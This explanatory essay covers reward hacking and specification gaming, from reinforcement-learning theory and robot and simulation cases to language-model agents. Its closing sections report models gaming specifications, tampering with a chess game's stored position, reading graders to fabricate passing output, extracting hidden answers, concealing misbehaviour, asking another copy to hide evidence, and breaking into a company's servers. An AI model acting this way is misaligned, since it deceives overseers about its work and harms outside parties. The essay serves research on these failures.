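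For the other four proxies, larger networks didn't reduce the true reward. When the researchers rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving. But longer training can also increase capability, and with a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The researchers chose the nine proxies by hand, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

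More recent results are mixed on whether more capable models hack rewards more. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, which resembles a phase transition. But Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found less hacking in stronger models. They gave coding agents 30 tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined these features. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, and stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results never closed completely, and more search didn't reliably reduce it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, though its largest 32-billion-parameter model still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under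 the better of two reward designs.

The SpecBench gap is an imprecise measure of exploitation. Some agents clearly gamed the tests, including one that wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, but a weak model whose program breaks when features interact may just have written a bad program. On the highway ramp, small networks could learn the intended behaviour, and only larger ones found the exploit. I think capability most plausibly increases hacking when the exploit is harder to find than the intended solution, and reduces it when the intended solution is harder to find.

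In the labyrinth, better control of the ball could make narrow gaps usable, but it could also raise the return from the legal route. The ETH team published no experiment showing which effect is larger.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy however good the learner is. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

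J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. CyberRunner's progress reward is hackable by this definition because it ranks a policy that skips parts of the maze above a legal one, while the rules of the game rank the legal policy higher.

A reward can sometimes leave something out without causing harm. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, and either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, because no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse under the true reward. But if the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

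Their main theorem shows that such harmless omissions are impossible for most learning systems. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a set where small changes to the action probabilities in any direction stay inside it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set of policies, and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies identically. Potential-based shaping is unhackable relative to the original reward because it preserves the ranking, but a proxy that changes the ranking at all is hackable.

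This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Each reward therefore defines one direction in the space of these visit counts that increases return fastest. Unless the two rewards share the same direction, some small change in the visit counts will always raise the return under one and lower it under the other. For example, a policy might skip in 1% of its runs and fall into holes slightly less often than one that never skips. It could then earn a higher progress reward but would score lower on an objective with a heavy enough penalty for skipping.

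Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible, because these sets also contain open sets. Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since identified.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, since training may never reach policies that the two rewards rank differently. Their theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. But the ball's position on a real board is continuous, and whether it has skipped part of the route depends on where it has been.

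*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea to world models by comparing the real environment with a learned model of it, rather than one reward with another. In a large set of policies, there is almost always a pair in which one policy does better than the other in the model but worse in reality. The vanishing fireballs were an example of this general problem. Limiting the policies to a finite set doesn't generally guarantee that such reversals are avoided, but the paper derives a limited planning horizon within which serious ones can't occur.

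### Proxies that fail once a policy optimises them

Designers usually pick a reward that tracks success in the behaviour they expect to see. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, such as normal human driving, and require the proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

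In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the designer can infer little from this correlation about what happens if they do. An optimised policy can spend much of its time in that situation, where the correlation weakens, though it may not disappear. Pan and colleagues measured correlations over whole runs and found that they were lower after training but usually still positive, even in cases of reward hacking.

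Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. (For insulin, they treated the patient's health as the true objective and cost as the proxy, the reverse of the earlier choice.) Higher numbers are better in every row:

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
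| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language-model training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five settings. Adding a penalty for departing from the base policy's behavior, shown in the last column, led to better results than the base policy in every setting. These figures use the best penalty strength found for each setting, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to identify.

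The penalty comes from a theorem that limits how much damage the proxy can do:

(true gain) ≥ (1/r)[(proxy gain) − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's visited states and actions differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 10, the bound is negative, so improvement is not guaranteed.

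In the labyrinth, a high correlation between the progress reward and the true reward doesn't rule out illegal shortcuts. If the base policy is a careful player who never skips, and the true reward is progress by legal play, the two rewards agree at every step, so r = 1. A designer who checked the progress reward against these runs would find nothing wrong. But the theorem applies only to policies that stay within the base policy's states and actions. Because this player never makes an illegal crossing, the theorem doesn't cover policies that do.

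Whether skipping counts as reward hacking under this definition also depends on the base policy. Suppose a policy covers 23% of the route legally before it skips, and progress after the skip doesn't count. Without discounting, the policy does worse than a player who legally covers half the route on average, so it is reward hacking if that player is the base policy. If the base policy is a beginner who averages 10%, it is an improvement and not reward hacking, even though it breaks the same rule.

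## Recorded cases in mazes, robots and simulated bodies

It is hard to tell whether CyberRunner's fault was unusual, because Bi and D'Andrea wrote so little about the skips. In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, first author of the DeepMind post on specification gaming, published a list that is the best-known place to look for similar cases. She began with 30 examples from several earlier collections, then took submissions through a public form. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from 2021 or later, has 62 entries. Most describe a case in a sentence or two and link to the original source.

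Krakovna includes a case only if the system clearly exploited its objective, and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. A walking robot that falls over would be listed if it learned to fall because falling scored well, but not if it just couldn't balance. Cases of goal misgeneralisation, where the reward was correct, are on a separate list. The boundary is still vague. In one entry, from a simulated football game, an attacker facing only a goalkeeper learned to kick the ball out of play, so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in and left the goal open. The exercise was meant to teach shooting past a goalkeeper, but the trick seems to be within the rules of the game.

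The list can't show how often specification gaming happens, because people submit failures that amuse or alarm them and nobody submits the training runs in which nothing went wrong. The entries also aren't independent, since three come from a single 1994 paper by Karl Sims. Only about half a dozen involve physical robots or circuits. This may reflect where researchers train their systems more than where gaming occurs, because a simulated robot can easily practise millions of times.

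The entries are more useful for finding out which parts of a specification can fail.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The recorded case closest to the labyrinth shortcut happened in a simulated maze and is newer than this copy of the list. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d’Oleire Uquillas describes humanoid agents that learned to catapult themselves over a maze wall because this was faster than walking around it. Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali, Michał Bortkiewicz and colleagues at Princeton and Warsaw University of Technology ran the experiment while studying how very deep neural networks affect reinforcement learning.

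The researchers gave the agent a target state and trained it to distinguish actions that lead to a given state from actions that don't. When a run missed its target, the software could treat the state the agent reached as the goal, so failed runs also provided training data. The agent had no reward for progress through the maze to exploit, but it still found the shortcut, because the objective was to reach the target and apparently nothing in it required the humanoid to go around walls.

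The leap appeared in networks with 256 or more layers, while reinforcement learning has typically used two to five. This fits the idea that more capable agents game more when the exploit is harder to find than the intended solution, because throwing a humanoid body over a wall surely takes more skill than walking around it. But this is only one behaviour in one maze, and the Princeton account describes the leap as a new ability, not a fault.

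In two simulated cases on Krakovna's list, agents learned unwanted behavior that their objectives didn't rule out. A robot arm that had to slide a block to a target position on a table learned to move the table, because the objective specified only where the block should end up. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena, a hider in rare cases learned to take a box and run away with it forever, unless the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Because this was rare, a designer could easily have trained a few times without the penalty, seen nothing wrong, and concluded that it was unnecessary.

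Designers sometimes rely on a physical obstacle instead of a rule, and this can fail too. In a 2015 experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper, but the arm found a way to hit a box so that the impact forced the gripper open. A labyrinth wall has a similar weakness, because any illegal move that it doesn't physically block remains possible.

### Objectives that measured the wrong thing

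Peter Vamplew's line-following robot failed in almost the opposite way to CyberRunner. Vamplew described it in a 2004 paper on teaching reinforcement learning with Lego robots, so it was presumably a physical machine. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. Vamplew wanted it to follow the track around a curve, but according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it stayed on the track without taking the curve.

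Vamplew's reward required the Lego robot to stay on the line but not to make progress along it. A progress reward like CyberRunner's would have discouraged the robot from reversing, since moving backwards lowers the path coordinate. However, CyberRunner's reward didn't require the ball to stay on the line.

A reward for moving toward a goal also has to penalise moving away from it. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal in a stable loop.

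Suppose, as an invented example, that the bicycle rides in a loop around the goal and the loop's centre is 5 metres from the goal. On each lap, the bicycle's distance to the goal falls by 10 metres and then rises by 10 metres. It receives credit for 10 metres of progress per lap, although it ends up where it started. Riding straight to the goal from 50 metres away earns 50 metres of credit once. Ignoring discounting, the loop earns as much after five laps and more with every further lap. If the reward subtracted the metres lost, a full lap would earn nothing.

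Ng, Harada and Russell describe a similar case in the paper where they proved the theorem on potential-based shaping. A soccer robot given an extra reward for touching the ball learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate against it.

Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but their objective described the final state too loosely. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the block.

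If the blocks are equally tall and one ignores the studs, the bottom face of an upturned block on the table is as high as that of an upright block on top of another, so both results earned the same reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

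Simulated bodies provide many cases like this, especially when the designer also lets the body change. All of the following come from the list:

| Intended behaviour | What the objective rewarded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving quickly | Speed | Very tall creatures that gained speed by falling over |
| Jumping | Height of the block that started closest to the ground | Creatures with a long pole that flipped over |
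| Travelling to a goal | Reaching the goal, with a body the agent could redesign | Legs so long that the body fell forward onto the goal |
| Carrying a ball on the back | Moving without dropping the ball | A ball lodged in a leg joint while the robot wiggled along |
| Tossing a pancake | Time the pancake spent off the ground | Throwing it as high as possible |

In the first three rows, the score would have worked for a body of ordinary proportions. A creature with short legs can't travel far by falling over, so its speed is a fair measure of how well it walks. Once the system could change the body, the score no longer measured the behaviour the designers wanted.

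The objective also depends on what the sensors can detect, so a penalty works only if the software can detect the violation. A Twitter user reported connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarding it for speed while penalising it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there were no bumpers on the back. A tweet is weak evidence that this happened as described, but the mechanism is plausible.

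### Faults in the simulator

In a simulator, the specification also includes the program that simulates physics. Many of the list's cases of this kind come from a 2018 collection of surprises in artificial evolution by Lehman and colleagues. In one, Feldt (1998) evolved programs for landing aircraft. Some of them produced forces that would have destroyed the aircraft but were too large for the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator recorded the forces as zero and gave the landing a perfect score.

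Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft-bodied creatures that got free energy from the floor. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, so a body can sink into the floor before the program detects a collision. At 5 metres per second with 10-millisecond steps, for example, it can sink up to 5 centimetres. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the creature out, and the creatures evolved to trigger this push, which moved them without effort.

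Agents have also exploited faulty walls in video games. Robots in NERO evolved a wiggle that carried them over walls they should have gone around, and an agent playing Sonic the Hedgehog slipped through the walls of a level to get further right, which raised its score. Game designers can prevent these shortcuts by repairing the walls. CyberRunner's shortcuts are similar but need a different fix, because the gaps in a BRIO board are part of the toy.

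Krakovna and colleagues consider simulator faults relevant to real machines because they see the underlying problem as a designer's false assumption about the world, which can also occur outside a simulator. Their example is a system for directing road traffic, whose designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

CyberRunner's designers avoided simulator faults by training on the real board, but training on physical hardware can also produce unintended solutions. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit that depended on a logic gate with no connection to the rest of it, apparently by exploiting physical quirks of the chip. The designers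 had assumed that the circuits were isolated from their surroundings or made of separate parts, and neither assumption was quite true.

### Judges that a policy can mislead

When success at a task is hard to define but easy to recognise, designers can ask people to judge the results and then train a reward model to predict those judgements. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators.

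The hand's behaviour required no more intention than CyberRunner's skips did, although people often say that the hand pretended to hold the ball. The judges approved of certain images, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and the policy learned to produce such images. Moving the hand into line with the ball is much easier than grasping it. A second camera would have ruled out this particular solution. Krakovna and colleagues also note that designers can correct such errors by collecting more feedback on the behaviour that exploits them.

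A reward model can also be wrong when the human judgements behind it are sound. In several Atari games, learned reward models rewarded near misses, such as a shot that barely missed a spider or a movement that seemed to reach a key but didn't. In Singh's robotics example from 2019, a classifier learned from images to tell whether a robot had pushed a green object onto a red marker, and its estimated probability of success served as the reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0, although the object wasn't on the marker. The classifier had never trained on failures of this kind.

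These cases show what can go wrong but not how often a policy exploits its judge. To measure that, researchers have to train the policy several times and compare the results with those from the same training under the true objective.

### Learned reward models on real robots

*RoboReward* (2026) explains that hand-written rewards for real robots are brittle and that labelling every run by hand takes a lot of work. Some researchers therefore give a vision-language model camera images and an instruction, and have it score the robot's progress or success. One reward model can serve many tasks, but its mistakes become part of the objective for each one.

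Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, provide the best measurements of the resulting errors. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres while the upper drawer was already partly open. They took a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further in simulation, with a success score from the vision-language model Robometer as its only reward. As a control, they trained the same policy with the true opening of the middle drawer as its reward. They counted a run as a wrong-drawer failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further.

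They then tested policies from the simulation on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with 120 trials for each row of the table:

| Reward used in further training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
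| Robometer with the other drawers put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures on the real arm, from 10 trials to 29, while training on the true opening left the number about the same. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. No policy was trained on the physical arm in this experiment, so the result shows that behavior learned from a flawed reward in simulation can carry over to a real machine.

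A team that tracked only the success rate would have been pleased with Robometer, because success rose too. It would also have been reassured by a standard test of the reward model. Given one successful run and one failed run at random from the initial policy, Robometer gave the successful run the higher score 85% of the time. This figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

A = λA_w + (1 − λ)A_o

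Here A_w is the probability that a success outscores a wrong-drawer failure, A_o is the probability that it outscores any other failure, and λ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. In the simulation, 72 of the 424 initial failures opened the wrong drawer, so λ was 0.17. A_w was 0.539, little better than chance, while A_o was 0.914. The formula gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or about 0.85. The reward model appeared accurate because most failures did not involve the wrong drawer and were easy to recognise.

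Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a standard formula for a policy that maximises its reward while staying close to its starting behaviour:

(new share of an outcome) ∝ (old share) × (average of e^(r/β) over runs with that outcome)

Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting behaviour. When β is large and the policy changes little, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all runs. In the simulation, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all runs. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both became more common, while low-scoring failures, in which the robot achieved little, became rarer.

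The wrong outcome can become more common without scoring higher than the right one, as long as it scores higher than the robot's usual failures. This was probably also true early in CyberRunner's training, when a longer legal run and a run with a skip would both have scored higher than the usual early fall into a hole.

Optimising harder for the score can do more damage. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy and a different arrangement of the drawers. They scored 20,992 runs with Robometer, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs were wrong-drawer failures. In a simpler set-up that concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, these failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

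The researchers also used the explanation to predict the effects of training. In a simulated stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. Before training, the researchers predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Across both tasks, the explanation matched the direction of change in all nine comparisons, seven of which the researchers had predicted in advance. Such a prediction requires labeling only one batch of runs from the initial policy. The batches in these studies contained between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 in one round of training.

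Even when the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores depended on the kind of action in the instruction, but not reliably on which drawer was named. Robometer's published training recipe also ends a run once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer runs, 89% of wrong-drawer failures crossed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

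The last row of the table shows a repair that worked. After each simulated run, the researchers copied the final state, returned the objects that the instruction didn't name to their starting positions, and made new images for Robometer to score. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the new images showed it closed. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs often nudged the other drawers too. For a similar reason, Bi and D'Andrea decided against a penalty for leaving the line.

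Luo and colleagues started from a policy that could already sometimes open drawers. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, let robots start with random movements and rewarded them only with a vision-language model's estimate of progress. They tested 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the reward model, on five with Gemini, and on 24 with the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1.

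The failures also differed. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, policies often achieved high estimated progress but almost no true success. For example, the robot might move so that its gripper hid an object, and the reward model would count the object as lifted. This is much like the simulated hand of 2017, except that software now evaluated the behavior.

The researchers reviewed 100 runs by hand. In 42% of failures with GPT-5, the main error was a report of success that the images contradicted. The share was 38% for Gemini 3 Pro, 35% for Gemini Robotics-ER and 9% for SOLE-R1. These percentages combine simulated and real runs, and each is based on only part of the 100, so they don't give a rate for real robots. The real-arm experiments also used only one training run per task and method. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

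SOLE-R1 resisted exploitation but sometimes missed real progress. Its most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief contact or change of state, such as a button press. A policy that receives no reward for a real step forward has trouble learning the rest of the task. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without real failed runs, reward hacking increased substantially, because the model scored positions too highly when they only looked close to the goal. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend training reward models on runs in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Singh's classifier had lacked negative examples of the kind its robot later produced.

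*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained for the Assemble-Nut task using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no classification of success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete too early, and the policy learned to trigger these false positives.

There is less evidence from policies that learned on a physical robot. *RoboReward* reports that its own 8-billion-parameter reward model led to better learning on a real robot than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse learning than rewards from a human. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that with RoboReward on a real Franka arm, the success rate did not improve reliably and people had to keep intervening, because the model did not reliably distinguish near-successes from successes.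 A policy could exploit that confusion by stopping just short of the goal, but the confusion could equally make the reward too noisy to learn from. The reported results don't distinguish between the two.

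## Rule-breaking in board games and by current AI agents

The marble labyrinth relies on the player to follow the marked line, because its walls don't block every illegal move. A board game played through software relies on the player much less, because the program checks each move and rejects illegal ones. A learning system can't move a rook diagonally, even if it would gain from doing so. A robot playing at a physical table has no program checking its moves. To offer the same protection as software, the labyrinth would have to put the ball back on the line after every skip.

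Systems have still won board games in ways the organisers didn't foresee, by exploiting gaps in the opponent's program, the rule for scoring the finished game, or the files that stored the position.

### A tic-tac-toe move too far away to store

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen ended his graduate course in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin with a tournament. The students' programs played tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, where a player needs five in a row to win. Most entries searched through possible moves. One used a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring networks and varies them.

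This network read the board and output the coordinates of its next move. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the network's output units used an exponential function so that it could select squares over a wide range. This also let it select squares extremely far away, and the network evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

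A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an opponent stores one byte for every square in the smallest square block that contains all the moves. A move 10,000 squares away in both directions then requires 100 megabytes, and a move a million squares away requires a terabyte. With an exponential output, the network only has to raise a unit's input from about 9.2 to 13.8 to get from the first distance to the second. (The storage scheme is an assumption, but any program that stored the empty squares in between would have had the same trouble.)

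The network broke no rule, because distant squares are legal moves on an infinite board. The tournament had good reason to count a crash as a loss, since otherwise a losing program could have escaped defeat by crashing. But this rule let a player win without getting five in a row, and an algorithm that selects for wins treats both kinds of win alike. An opponent that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed this way.

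Miikkulainen is one of the paper's many co-authors, so the account is close to first-hand. It is only a paragraph long, though, and gives no win rate.

### An early pass in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board. A player may pass instead, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them from capture, and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee.

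Software needs a scoring rule that doesn't depend on the players' agreement. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, each player scores their own stones plus the empty areas that touch only their own colour. A few doomed black stones can therefore stop White from scoring a large area if White doesn't capture them before the game ends.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a system to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The system learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to its weights.

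The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones there. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that KataGo predicts a high chance of winning and could easily capture most of these stones. KataGo passes instead, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

For example, suppose each side has placed 70 stones. Black, the adversary, controls a corner of 90 points, including 40 of its stones. Its other 30 stones are scattered among White's 70 stones and 171 empty points, and touch every empty area there. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. (I have made up the position; the bonus is the one in the experiments.)

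| Method of counting | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, dead stones removed | 90 | 277.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor | 120 | 76.5 |

The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and human amateurs can beat the adversary. When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% if it used an approximation that needed less computing power.

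Go players and AI researchers argued about the result. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, one commenter objected that KataGo wins the published games under every rule set that humans use. On this view, the attack exploits a technicality, and KataGo's early pass even shows that it plays the way people want.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had been trained and configured to use. KataGo's network receives the rules in force as an input, and the researchers had switched off an optional setting that makes it pass sooner to be less annoying to human opponents. The version of Tromp-Taylor they used removes some dead stones automatically, but only inside areas whose surrounding stones the opponent could never capture, even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo passed before its area was that secure.

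Another commenter accepted all this but didn't think the fault was worth fixing. The commenter argued that KataGo's network misjudges some positions, but that a little search corrects these errors and hardly anyone runs KataGo with too little search to do so. Training it to recognise such positions might also make it weaker at normal Go. Replying for the researchers on Reddit, the user ARGleave conceded that it was reasonable to call the attack "a little contrived".

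KataGo's early pass is a weakness rather than specification gaming, because it made KataGo lose under its own objective. The adversary didn't game its specification either. Its designers wanted it to find a weakness in KataGo, and it did so using only legal moves. If they had wanted a strong Go player and measured strength by wins against KataGo, the same behaviour would have been a clear case of specification gaming.

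The researchers tried to fix this by barring KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its fully secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule can hurt KataGo in standoffs called seki, where whichever player moves first loses stones. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the version with the new rule has to move and loses by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs consistently.

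The researchers also found an attack that doesn't depend on passing. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This attack won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The complaint about a scoring technicality doesn't apply to this attack, because captured stones are removed from the board under any rules.

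KataGo's developers began training it on positions from this attack in December 2022. A later page of *Adversarial policies in Go* reports another attack, which beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

### Language models told to beat a chess engine

In early 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish at Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, told language models to win at chess against the engine Stockfish. According to Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, the models always played Black. They were unlikely to win by ordinary play, but they could access files on the computer running the game.

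*Entries Tagged "chess"* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes TIME's report of the results. The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials, or about one in six of its attempts. In TIME's example, it altered the stored position in its own favour, and Stockfish resigned. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) adds that some models, including o1-preview, used Stockfish itself to help them win.

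The other models in TIME's list were o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview, and none of them tried to cheat without a hint. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the hint given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a statement that normal play would not succeed. Some models still couldn't work out how to cheat. (The 2026 paper also names o3, not o3-mini, among the models that cheated by default, which may reflect a later round of tests.)

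The hint changed what some of the models did, even though it contained no instruction to cheat. A cheating rate from this study therefore describes a model together with its prompt. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out that the design also made winning conflict with playing fairly. The results are good evidence of what these models could do under that conflict, but they don't show how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

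CyberRunner needed repeated practice and a reward before it took its shortcut regularly. The chess models weren't trained during the study. They received a written instruction and found an exploit within a single game, so a designer can't count on seeing the behaviour develop gradually.

### Cheating in evaluations in 2026

The 2025 chess models are now old, but the problem persists. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested mostly 2025 models in eight settings. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the model could score well by inventing an answer. In another, it could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. In two programming settings, one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so only an incorrect program could pass every test.

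Every model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after the training.

Cheating has also made it harder to measure what new models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted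 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts may sound like a fair compromise, but it left no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as failures is METR's standard method. It may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have solved some of those tasks honestly. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

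A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Whether the agent knows the rule

Nothing in CyberRunner's inputs or original reward represented the rule against skipping. A language model, by contrast, can usually state the rules of chess if asked. But it may not use that knowledge when it acts, so its cheating is not necessarily deliberate. A reasonable test for deliberate cheating is whether the model represents an action as against the rules and takes it anyway to gain an advantage.

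Some of the models' own text suggests that they recognize a loophole before using it. During one chess game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the position. In a task where the input file was empty, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary in that format. CyberRunner has no comparable step between finding a shortcut and using it.

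Concealment is further evidence that a system represents an action as disallowed, since it would otherwise have little reason to hide it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI also told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence.

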